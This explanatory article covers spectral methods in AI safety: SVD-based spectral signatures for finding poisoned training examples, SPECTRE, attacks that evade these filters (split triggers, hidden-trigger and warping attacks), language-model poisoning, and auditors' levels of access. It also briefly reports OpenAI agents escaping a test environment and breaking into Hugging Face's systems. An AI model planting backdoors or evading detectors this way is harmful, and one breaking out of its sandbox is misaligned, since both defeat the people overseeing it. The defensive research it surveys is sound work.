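# Spectral and frequency-domain methods in AI safety research

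## What a spectrum is and what safety researchers take the spectrum of

Spectral methods use mathematics to split an object into simple components and measure how strong each one is. The list of strengths is the object's spectrum. The word comes from optics, where a prism spreads a beam of light into its colours, and engineers have long applied the same idea to sound, images and vibrations. In artificial intelligence (AI), the object may be an image, a table of numbers inside a neural network, or the function a network has learned. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, use spectra to look for tampered training data and hidden behaviours, and to flag answers that are probably wrong.

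The term "spectral" covers two families of methods. Matrix methods find the directions along which an object acts or varies and rank them by strength. Frequency methods write an object as a sum of waves and order the waves by how fast they vary.

### Ranking directions by strength

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix turns it into another vector. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix M as a sum of pieces that each act along a single direction:

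M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is an input direction of length 1. The matrix sends it to the output direction uᵢ and scales its length by the singular value σᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The pieces are ordered from the largest σᵢ to the smallest.

Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (4, 4), which points the same way and is four times as long. It turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), twice as long. The singular values are therefore 4 and 2, and the decomposition is:

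```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

The squares of the four original entries add up to 20, as do the squares of the singular values (16 + 4). The first piece accounts for 80 per cent of the matrix's squared size, so keeping only that piece gives a crude but recognisable copy. Matrices inside a language model have thousands of directions, and most matrix methods assume that the few with the largest singular values carry the information of interest. The first of these, v₁, is called the top singular vector.

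Eigenvalues are closely related to singular values. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. In the example, the eigenvalues equal the singular values because the matrix is symmetric and neither eigenvalue is negative. In general the two lists differ, and a non-square matrix has singular values but no eigenvalues.

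The same matrix can also describe data. Suppose each row of a dataset holds two measurements. The covariance matrix has the variance of each measurement on its diagonal and their covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, off the diagonal. If both variances are 3 and the covariance is 1, it is the matrix above. Its eigenvectors describe the shape of the cloud of data points, which spreads most along (1, 1), with variance 4, and least along (1, −1), with variance 2. In practice, an analyst centres the data by subtracting the average row from every row, then takes the SVD of the result. The top right singular vector is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. This procedure is called principal component analysis, or PCA. Without centring, the top direction may simply point towards the average.

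### Sorting components by frequency

The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 5, 9, 5 has an average of 7, so its constant part is 7, 7, 7, 7. Subtracting that leaves 2, −2, 2, −2, which alternates at every pixel and is the fastest wave the row can hold. Multiplying the pixels by +1, −1, +1, −1, adding the results and dividing by four gives this wave's strength: (9 − 5 + 9 − 5) / 4 = 2. A row of four pixels can also contain a slower wave that completes one cycle over all four pixels, but its strength here is zero. The spectrum, from slowest to fastest, is therefore 7, 0, 2. A simple blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbour would keep the constant part and erase the alternating one.

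For a row of N values x₀ to x_{N−1}, the general recipe is:

X_k = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

Here k is the number of full cycles the wave makes across the row (values of k above N/2 repeat the slower waves in mirror image), and the size of X_k is the wave's strength. For a picture, the transform runs along both rows and columns. Low frequencies contain broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies contain fine texture, sharp edges and most of the visible noise.

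SVD computes its directions from the matrix it is applied to, whereas a Fourier transform uses the same waves for every signal of a given length. Those waves make sense only where the values come in a meaningful order, as pixels do. The neurons of a network have no such order. Swapping two of them leaves the singular values of a weight matrix unchanged but changes its Fourier spectrum. Frequency methods therefore appear mostly in work on images and learned functions, and matrix methods in work on network internals. One exception is GraCeFul, a defence against tampered data that applies a cosine transform (a close relative of the Fourier transform) to network internals before clustering training examples. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an SVD method for the same job and uses GraCeFul as a baseline.

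### Networks, fine-tuning and backdoors

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and applies a non-linear function. The entries of these matrices are the weights. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would change the model's error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. Large language models read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and form a representation of every token at every layer. They also compute attention maps, which are tables of how heavily each token draws on the tokens before it.

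Fine-tuning means training a trained model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, ΔW. If the same vector a enters a layer before and after fine-tuning, the two matrix products differ by ΔW·a, so the SVD of ΔW ranks the changes that fine-tuning made.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, together called a LoRA adapter, whose product serves as ΔW. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 4, which Zhao and colleagues use on a model with 7 billion weights, an adapter for such a layer stores 32,768 numbers, and its ΔW has at most four nonzero singular values.

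A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built one by adding a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelling them as birds. As few as 250 doctored pictures, 5 per cent of the number in one class, were enough. The share of planted examples is called the poison fraction, written ε. The trained network still classified 92 to 93 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but it put close to 90 per cent of the images with the trigger into the attacker's class. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the tester does not know the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, study backdoored language models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string.

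Many detectors give each case a score instead of a verdict. Researchers compare them by AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable when bad cases are rare. If one message in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary messages raises about a hundred false alarms for every real trigger.

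### Which objects researchers decompose

| Object | Usual spectrum | Safety question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, mostly images | Fourier transform | Which frequencies does the model rely on, and how easily do disturbances there mislead it? | Inputs and outputs |
| Representations | SVD of centred representations | Which training examples did an attacker plant? | Training data and activations |
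| Gradients | Singular values of each example's gradient | Which fine-tuning examples did an attacker plant? | Training data and weights |
| Weights | Singular values or eigenvalues | Does the model contain a backdoor? How well did training go? | Weights |
| Weight differences | SVD of ΔW | What did fine-tuning add? | Weights of both versions |
| Attention maps | Eigenvalues of a matrix built from the map | Is this answer likely to be wrong? | Activations |
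| Learned functions | Fourier transform over the possible inputs | By what procedure does the network reach its answers? | Outputs for many inputs, and usually weights and activations |

Whether a spectral method works can depend on what the spectrum is taken of. Tran and colleagues first tried SVD on the raw pixels of their poisoned images and found nothing, because ordinary pictures vary so much that one altered pixel makes no visible difference. In the later layers of the trained network, the poisoned images were clearly different from the rest. Tran and colleagues attribute this to training, which amplifies the trigger because it is a strong clue to the false label. Each example's position along the top singular vector then gives an outlier score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models of source code, where attacks succeeded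 every time even with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned.

Zhao and colleagues give a different reason for taking the spectrum of gradients. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces a few directions the model already uses, while a poisoned example must also teach the model to link the trigger to the attacker's response. Learning that link should spread the gradient over more directions and flatten its spectrum.

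Analysing a model's representations reveals only the behaviour that the available data trigger, a limitation that weight differences avoid. Zhong and Raghunathan ran PCA on the representations of a backdoored language model. The triggered prompts separated from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. An inspector of an unknown model may have no triggered prompts at all, which is a good reason to examine the weights directly. Weight analysis was one of the main lines of work in the research programme that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes.

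Researchers also take the spectrum of attention maps to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that are false or unsupported. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) treat each map as a network of links between tokens. They suspect that bottlenecks in the flow of information accompany hallucinations. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.889 on trivia questions put to a model with 8 billion weights.

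### Levels of access

Analysts can only decompose objects they can obtain, so access limits the choice of method. Five kinds of access matter here. With inputs and outputs only, an analyst can send queries and read the answers. Access to internal activations adds the representations and attention maps that arise while the model runs. An analyst with the weights can compute all of these, and gradients as well. A trusted earlier version provides a second set of weights, from before the change under suspicion. Access to training data is separate, since an analyst may have the weights but no training data, or the reverse.

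Policy papers use coarser labels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals, such as hidden activations) and white-box access (everything, including gradients and the freedom to fine-tune). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". For spectral work, access to a trusted earlier version of the model should also be a separate category. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the weights without using the earlier model, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

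More access to a model does not always improve a detector. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights, and varied how many layers the detectors could read. The first hidden layer they opened, the one nearest the output, mattered most. Further layers did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the training data, but larger detectors did. These detectors were not spectral, and spectral methods leave less room to make up for missing access in other ways, because an analyst cannot compute ΔW without the earlier weights, however many queries the developer allows.

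Only the developer has access to all five levels for closed frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models whose weights outsiders cannot see. The public has only inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators have often had little more than the public. Sometimes they have had less. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

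Both leading American labs gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn. In October Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors may receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals, so it should have the activations that several spectral methods require. METR's access includes sampling from checkpoints, but nobody can compute ΔW from sampled outputs alone. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*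 (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The public also learns little about training data. OpenAI scores zero for disclosing its largest public data sources in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and read its activations, though the largest models need a lot of it. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, and Mistral had released the weights of Mistral Large 4 a week earlier. Large 4 has 1 trillion weights and uses 52 billion of them for each task. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200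 or B300 chips. Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Methods that read only weights need less hardware, because an analyst can load and decompose one matrix at a time without running the model.

Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi blog as a post-trained version of K3, which is also open-weight, so an outsider can compute ΔW by subtracting K3's weights. K3 may not count as trusted, though, because it comes from the same developer, and a backdoor already present in K3 could cancel out in the subtraction. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, so no other company's model can serve as the earlier version. An analyst would need a checkpoint from Mistral, such as the preview that preceded the last three weeks of training.

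Training data remains the scarcest of the five. Developers often release weights without the full training data, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, so researchers cannot search that data for planted examples. The American institute Ai2 is an exception, publishing its Olmo 3 model with intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and the preferred and rejected responses that shaped the model's behaviour.

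## Finding poisoned training examples with the top singular vector

One way to stop a backdoor is to find the planted examples in the training data and train again without them. Usually, an organisation trains an image classifier on pictures from outsiders. An attacker can add marked pictures with false labels and may know how the organisation trains its network, but does not run the training. Tran and colleagues proposed a spectral method for this setting in 2018. They used the term "spectral signature" for the trace that poisoned examples leave in the spectrum of a network's representations. Researchers still use the method as a baseline when testing new attacks and defences.

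### The procedure

The method handles one class at a time, so ε here means the poisoned share of a single class. If an attacker adds marked planes with the label "bird", only the bird class contains poison. The defender does not know which class that is and repeats the same steps for all of them:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Pass every image of one class through the network and record its representation rᵢ at a chosen layer.
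3. Compute the class average r̄, subtract it from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the matrix's top right singular vector, v.
5. Give each image the outlier score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄)·v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks likely.
7. When all classes are done, train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

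The projection must be squared because v and −v are equally valid singular vectors, so the poisoned images may lie at either end. The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin, but it also means removing clean images. A defender who allows for 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each class. With ten classes, that is 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are harmless. The defender would remove just as many from an unpoisoned dataset, because the method ranks images by suspicion but doesn't determine whether an attack took place.

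### Why the top direction can point at the poison

A poisoned class is a mixture of two groups. Let μ_D and Σ_D be the mean and covariance of the clean representations, μ_W and Σ_W those of the poisoned ones, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W the gap between the means. The covariance of the mixture is then:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along the line joining the two means. If it adds enough, that line becomes roughly the direction of greatest variance, which SVD finds.

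Tran and colleagues turn this into a lemma. Suppose that ε is below one half and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold on the distance from the overall mean, measured along v, separates the groups. Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie within it.

The proof first shows that v points roughly along Δ. The variance along v is at least as large as along any other direction, so it is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The spread within the two groups can supply at most σ² of that. The rest must come from the gap between the means, which gives:

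(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖²

Along v, the means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart. The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction σ²/T² of any group lies further than T from its own mean. For T = σ/√ε that fraction is ε, so nearly all of each group falls in a band around its own mean, and the two bands do not overlap. When ε is small, the overall mean is almost the same as the clean mean, so the poisoned band is the one further from it. As ε approaches one half, the overall mean moves to the midpoint between the groups, and distance from it becomes a less reliable way to identify the poisoned band. Tran and colleagues call the constants in the argument somewhat arbitrary.

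Suppose, for example, that the clean representations have variance 1 in every direction, and the poisoned ones have the same spread but a mean 12 units away. The squared distance is then 144, which meets the lemma's requirement of at least 120 at ε = 0.05. The variance along the shift is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144, or about 7.8, compared with 1 in every other direction. Clean images score about 1.4 on average, and poisoned images about 131.

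At ε = 0.001, the variance along the shift is only about 1.14, and the lemma would require the poison to be 77 units away. In a class of 5,000 images with 100-dimensional representations, chance alone produces a direction with a measured variance of about 1.3, so SVD would probably pick a meaningless direction instead of the shift. The five poisoned images are still 12 standard deviations from the clean mean, so they would be easy to spot along the shift, but they are too few to reveal that direction.

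Real representations also vary much more in some directions than in others. If the clean images in the example had variance 9 along some unrelated direction, v would point there even at ε = 0.05, and the poisoned images would get ordinary scores.

The lemma also does not strictly cover datasets of realistic size. Tran and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, with a constant of 10 in place of 6, but it requires on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples, where d is the length of the representation and n is the number of examples. With a representation of 4,096 numbers and 5 per cent poison, that is hundreds of thousands of images per class. The lemma explains why the method can work, but researchers still have to test it in experiments.

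### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their network was a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, and its position and colour were random in most attacks.

Their main results cover eight attacks, each run with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 250, between 74 and 99.8 per cent of test images with the trigger were assigned to the attacker's class. The removal step caught every poisoned image in four of the attacks and missed 7, 10, 24 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Partial removal was enough in the attack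 that left 57 images behind, though that attack was also the weakest to begin with. Its success rate fell from 74 to 2 per cent, against 1.2 per cent for a clean network. With 500 poisoned images, the removal step missed at most 7 in any attack.

The spectrum changed as the lemma predicts. Adding 500 marked planes to the birds raised the top singular value of the centred representations from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the cats, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

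The same measurements show that the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 500 planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.2 units. Since they made up one eleventh of the enlarged class, their average must have been about 68 units from the birds' average, a squared distance of roughly 4,600. The largest variance among the clean birds was about 285, so the lemma would require a squared distance of about 18,800. The actual value was a quarter of the requirement for the birds and about half for the cats, yet the method removed nearly all the poison in attacks of this size. The lemma asks for more separation than was needed because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for the worst possible distribution, and real representations have fewer extreme values than that.

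Tran and colleagues also made the task harder by merging cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", whose clean images vary more. The method still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs that targeted this class.

The method fails on raw pixels because the trigger changes the image too little. A CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel alters three of them, which moves the image by a squared distance of at most 3. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 moves it by about 31. Differences in lighting alone therefore outweigh the trigger, while at ε = 0.05 the lemma requires a squared distance of 120 times the largest variance. Training amplifies the trigger relative to other variation, but SVD was still needed to separate the poisoned examples. In the learned representations, the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped considerably,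 and projecting them onto a random direction did not separate them either.

### Choosing a layer, a poison fraction and a direction

Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit (a small block of layers in a ResNet), because removing images based on its output caught the most poisoned ones on average. A real defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so they can't choose a layer this way. Many of the later layers also worked, however, which makes the problem less serious.

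The number of poisoned images the defender assumes matters more. The method removes 1.5 times that number from each class, so if the defender assumes 50 and the attacker has planted 250 in one class, it removes 75 images from that class and leaves at least 175 poisoned ones. Assuming 1,000 is safer but discards 1,500 images from every class, or 30 per cent of the data.

An attacker can exploit the reliance on a single direction by splitting the poisoned images into groups, marking each group with a different pixel, and showing all the pixels together once the network is in use. Each group shifts the representations in a different direction. Jonathan Hayase and colleagues tried this in 2021 with two pixels and 500 images of trucks labelled as deer. The 2018 method removed only 172 of the 500, and the combined trigger still worked on the retrained network 91 per cent of the time.

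They also had less success against the plain one-pixel attack than Tran and colleagues did. The method found 103 of 250 poisoned trucks, and none when there were only 125. With 500 poisoned images, the number removed ranged from 195 to 491 across ten pairs of classes. The method's success evidently depends a good deal on which classes and which pixel the attacker picks.

### Whitening the representations first

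The same group proposed SPECTRE to address the problem of the unrelated direction with variance 9. If the defender knew the covariance of the clean images, a linear rescaling called whitening could give them variance 1 in every direction. The clean variation would then no longer dominate, and the poison would stand out again.

The defender has only the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Whitening with the mixture's covariance would give every direction variance 1, including the one that points to the poison, so there would be no top direction to find. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points too extreme for a bell-shaped distribution until the estimate settles. Such estimators need a lot of data in high dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to their k strongest directions.

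After whitening, each image gets a "quantum entropy" score, a compromise between its distance from the centre, which counts all directions equally, and its projection on the top direction alone. Distance works badly when a weak signal lies in one direction, and projection works badly when a strong signal spreads over several. As before, the defender removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images.

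SPECTRE removed 249 of the 250 truck images with a one-pixel trigger and 495 of the 500 that carried one of two pixels, and retraining then eliminated the backdoor in both cases. With k fixed at 20, it removed 76.5 per cent of the poison on average but none in the worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k and keeps the one that produces the most extreme scores, which raised the average to 98 per cent and the minimum to 87 per cent. Comparing classes in the same way also identified the target class in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

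Some attacks still got past SPECTRE. In one, 125 images of dogs were labelled as cats, and each carried one of three trigger pixels. SPECTRE found only one of these images, and the combined trigger still worked 67 per cent of the time after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged its representations of the poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined.

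Tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) examines attacks on distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. In its tests, SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on pictures of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent, even though the testers specified which class to search.

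Even a good filter may not be enough when a model is trained continually. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, studied systems in which a central server keeps updating a model with contributions from many clients. They gave the first theoretical justification for defences like SPECTRE, but also found that a little poisoned data gets through in each round and accumulates. With 3 per cent of clients malicious, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100 per cent under every existing defence they tried, though this took longest with SPECTRE. Their solution was a second model for the suspect class, trained on filtered data and stopped early, before it could learn the backdoor.

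### Poison that does not stand out

Whitening helps when poisoned representations differ from clean ones in a direction that is hard to find, but some attacks aim to remove the difference itself. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The trigger appears only when the attacker uses it. They slightly adjusted the pixels of a picture of the target class until its representation resembled that of a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. A human checker sees, for example, a normal terrier labelled "terrier".

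In these experiments, the victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to tell two classes apart. Adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones reduced accuracy on images with the trigger to 44 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98 per cent.

Saha and colleagues then ran the 2018 method on ten pairs of classes. To make detection easier, they specified which class to search and had the method remove 135 of the 900 images. In eight pairs it found none of the 100 poisoned images, and in the other two it found 55 and 8. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 each time. The poisoned images in most pairs must therefore have been unusually close to the average along the top direction, which suggests that v captured ordinary variation among the clean images. There was also less reason to expect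 a signature in this set-up, because Tran and colleagues rely on training to amplify the trigger, but here the training images did not contain the trigger and the layers that produce the representations were frozen.

Poisoned examples with visibly false labels can also lack a signature. *WaNet* (2021) introduces a trigger that slightly warps the whole image instead of marking one spot. In a test with 5,000 clean and 1,172 poisoned images, the 2018 method could not filter out the poisoned images, even though they made up 19 per cent of the set. As a possible explanation, the paper suggests that older triggers create a signature by acting through a few dominant neurons.

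More recent attacks can hide well with little poisoned data. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks by how clearly the poisoned representations form a separate cluster. It used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3 per cent of the training data poisoned, a classic patch trigger scored 0.36. An attack designed to blend in scored 0.05 and still succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Another, Narcissus, which keeps the correct labels, scored −0.01 and succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

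These scores come from a two-dimensional map of the representations, so they do not directly measure what SVD would find. The stealthy attacks also have drawbacks. The one designed to blend in succeeded only 3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and Narcissus needs a conspicuous trigger when the attacker uses the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues also caution against generalising across architectures. The rankings of attacks by how well they hide were similar on two convolutional networks, the older type of image model, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between one of these networks and a small vision transformer was only 0.35, partly because some attacks barely worked on the transformer.

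### When half the class is poisoned

The method can also fail when too much of the dataset is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger. The AUC fell from 0.934 with 1 per cent of the dataset poisoned to 0.545, close to guessing, with 10 per cent poisoned. At 10 per cent, the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. Tamang says the drop in AUC is unexplained.

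Part of the decline comes from the way Tamang scores images. Each one receives its rank within its own class, so the most extreme images of a clean class rank as high as the poison. This puts a ceiling on the AUC even when every poisoned image outranks every clean one in the target class. The ceiling follows from the class sizes:

| Dataset | Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Highest possible AUC | Measured AUC |
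|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.94 | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.96 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the method got almost the highest possible score, but the defender still has to work out which class contains the poisoned images. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, flagging the 235 highest-ranked images caught only 31 per cent of the poisoned ones, because most of the flagged images were harmless ones from the other class.

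Only the last row shows a real failure, probably because the outlier score measures distance from the class average. When half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it. The top singular vector may still point toward the poisoned group, but squaring the projection removes the sign that shows which side of the average each example is on. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half. A defender who plotted the projections before squaring them might see two clear clusters.

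### Access, cost and scale

The method requires the full training data with class labels, and access to the activations of a network trained on that data. Data for language models often has no class labels, and *GradSentry* screens it using gradients instead.

Training the network twice takes most of the compute. The SVD takes much less, although one standard routine ran out of memory on Tamang's computer with matrices of about 5,000 by 8,192. A defender who wants only the top vector can use a faster method. SPECTRE adds the robust estimation and the search for k. Hayase and colleagues used about 100 GPU hours for training and retraining across all their experiments, and about 200 processor-core hours for running the defences. The largest image model in these tests is probably AlexNet, with about 60 million weights, and the method missed most of the poison there.

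## Screening the training data of language models

The 2018 method searches one class of images at a time. The training data of a text-generating model has no classes, because each example pairs a prompt with a response that can be almost anything. The defender therefore has to search the whole dataset at once, and the poisoned examples make up a smaller share of it. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images amount to 5 per cent of one class but 0.5 per cent of all the training images. The clean examples also vary more, because they cover every topic in the data.

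The choice of what to decompose is also less obvious for a language model than for an image classifier. An image classifier produces one representation per picture at each layer, and a short list of class scores. A language model produces a representation for every token and, at every position, a score for each token in its vocabulary. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this difference as the reason most older backdoor defences do not work on generative models.

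Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the 2018 method to two models that generate a name for a piece of code, word by word. They pooled all the examples and tried several representations. Vectors for individual code tokens did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The output of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the code, worked for only one of the models. For the other, they used the vectors it draws on to generate each word, and kept each example's highest score.

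They also measured outliers along the top k singular vectors rather than only the first. In pooled data, many ordinary differences between examples can each contribute more variance than the ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² that the poison adds, so the poison's direction may rank tenth or thirtieth.

### Tuning the method on models of code

Later work on code mostly copied one setting, in which k = 10 and the defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examines whether other settings work better. The models were trained to summarise Python functions, and the backdoor made them give the same reassuring summary for any function that contained the trigger. The three triggers were a fixed snippet, a randomly varied snippet, and changes adapted to each function. None altered what the code does. Each trigger was used with 1, 5 and 10 per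 cent of the data poisoned, which gave nine attacks.

The study compared 28 settings on each attack. They combined seven values of k from 1 to 50, representations from two models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and removal of 10 or 15 per cent of the data. At 1 per cent poison, both the usual setting and the best one stopped all three attacks. At higher rates the two differed:

| Trigger | Poison fraction | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
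|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Randomly varied | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Randomly varied | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the function | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to the function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

By the study's count, the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, and tuning lowered attack success in those six by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Both settings completely stopped one of the six, so tuning improved protection in only five. A real defender could not expect gains this large, because the researchers chose the best setting by retraining the model and measuring how often the trigger still worked, which requires knowing the trigger.

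The number of directions, k, mattered most when poison was rare. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time on average with k of 3 or less, and 11 per cent of the time with k of 10 or more, as expected if a small ε pushes the poison's direction down the ranking. The study's recommendation of a low k at higher poison rates rests on thin evidence. At 5 per cent, average attack success was 76 per cent with few directions and 82 per cent with many, and each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points. Removing 15 per cent of the data worked better than removing 10 per cent, with attacks succeeding 67 per cent of the time on average rather than 78 per cent.

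A defender does not know the poison rate either, but the study suggests a rough test for it. If the test data contain the same poison as the training data, a heavily poisoned model scores suspiciously well. At 10 per cent poison, the models scored about 26 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 17.7 for a clean model. A normal score suggests that poison is rare or absent, in which case a high k is the safer choice.

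Researchers often judge filters by recall, the share of poisoned examples removed. Across all the settings, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with actual protection, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use them to compare methods, but a defender cannot use them to choose one.

An attack may still succeed when very little poisoned data remains after screening. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion weights, 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success rates of two attacks, to 12.5 and 50 per cent. The attack with the fixed trigger still worked every time, although more than 99.9 per cent of the remaining data was clean.

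### Counting documents instead of percentages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. It failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

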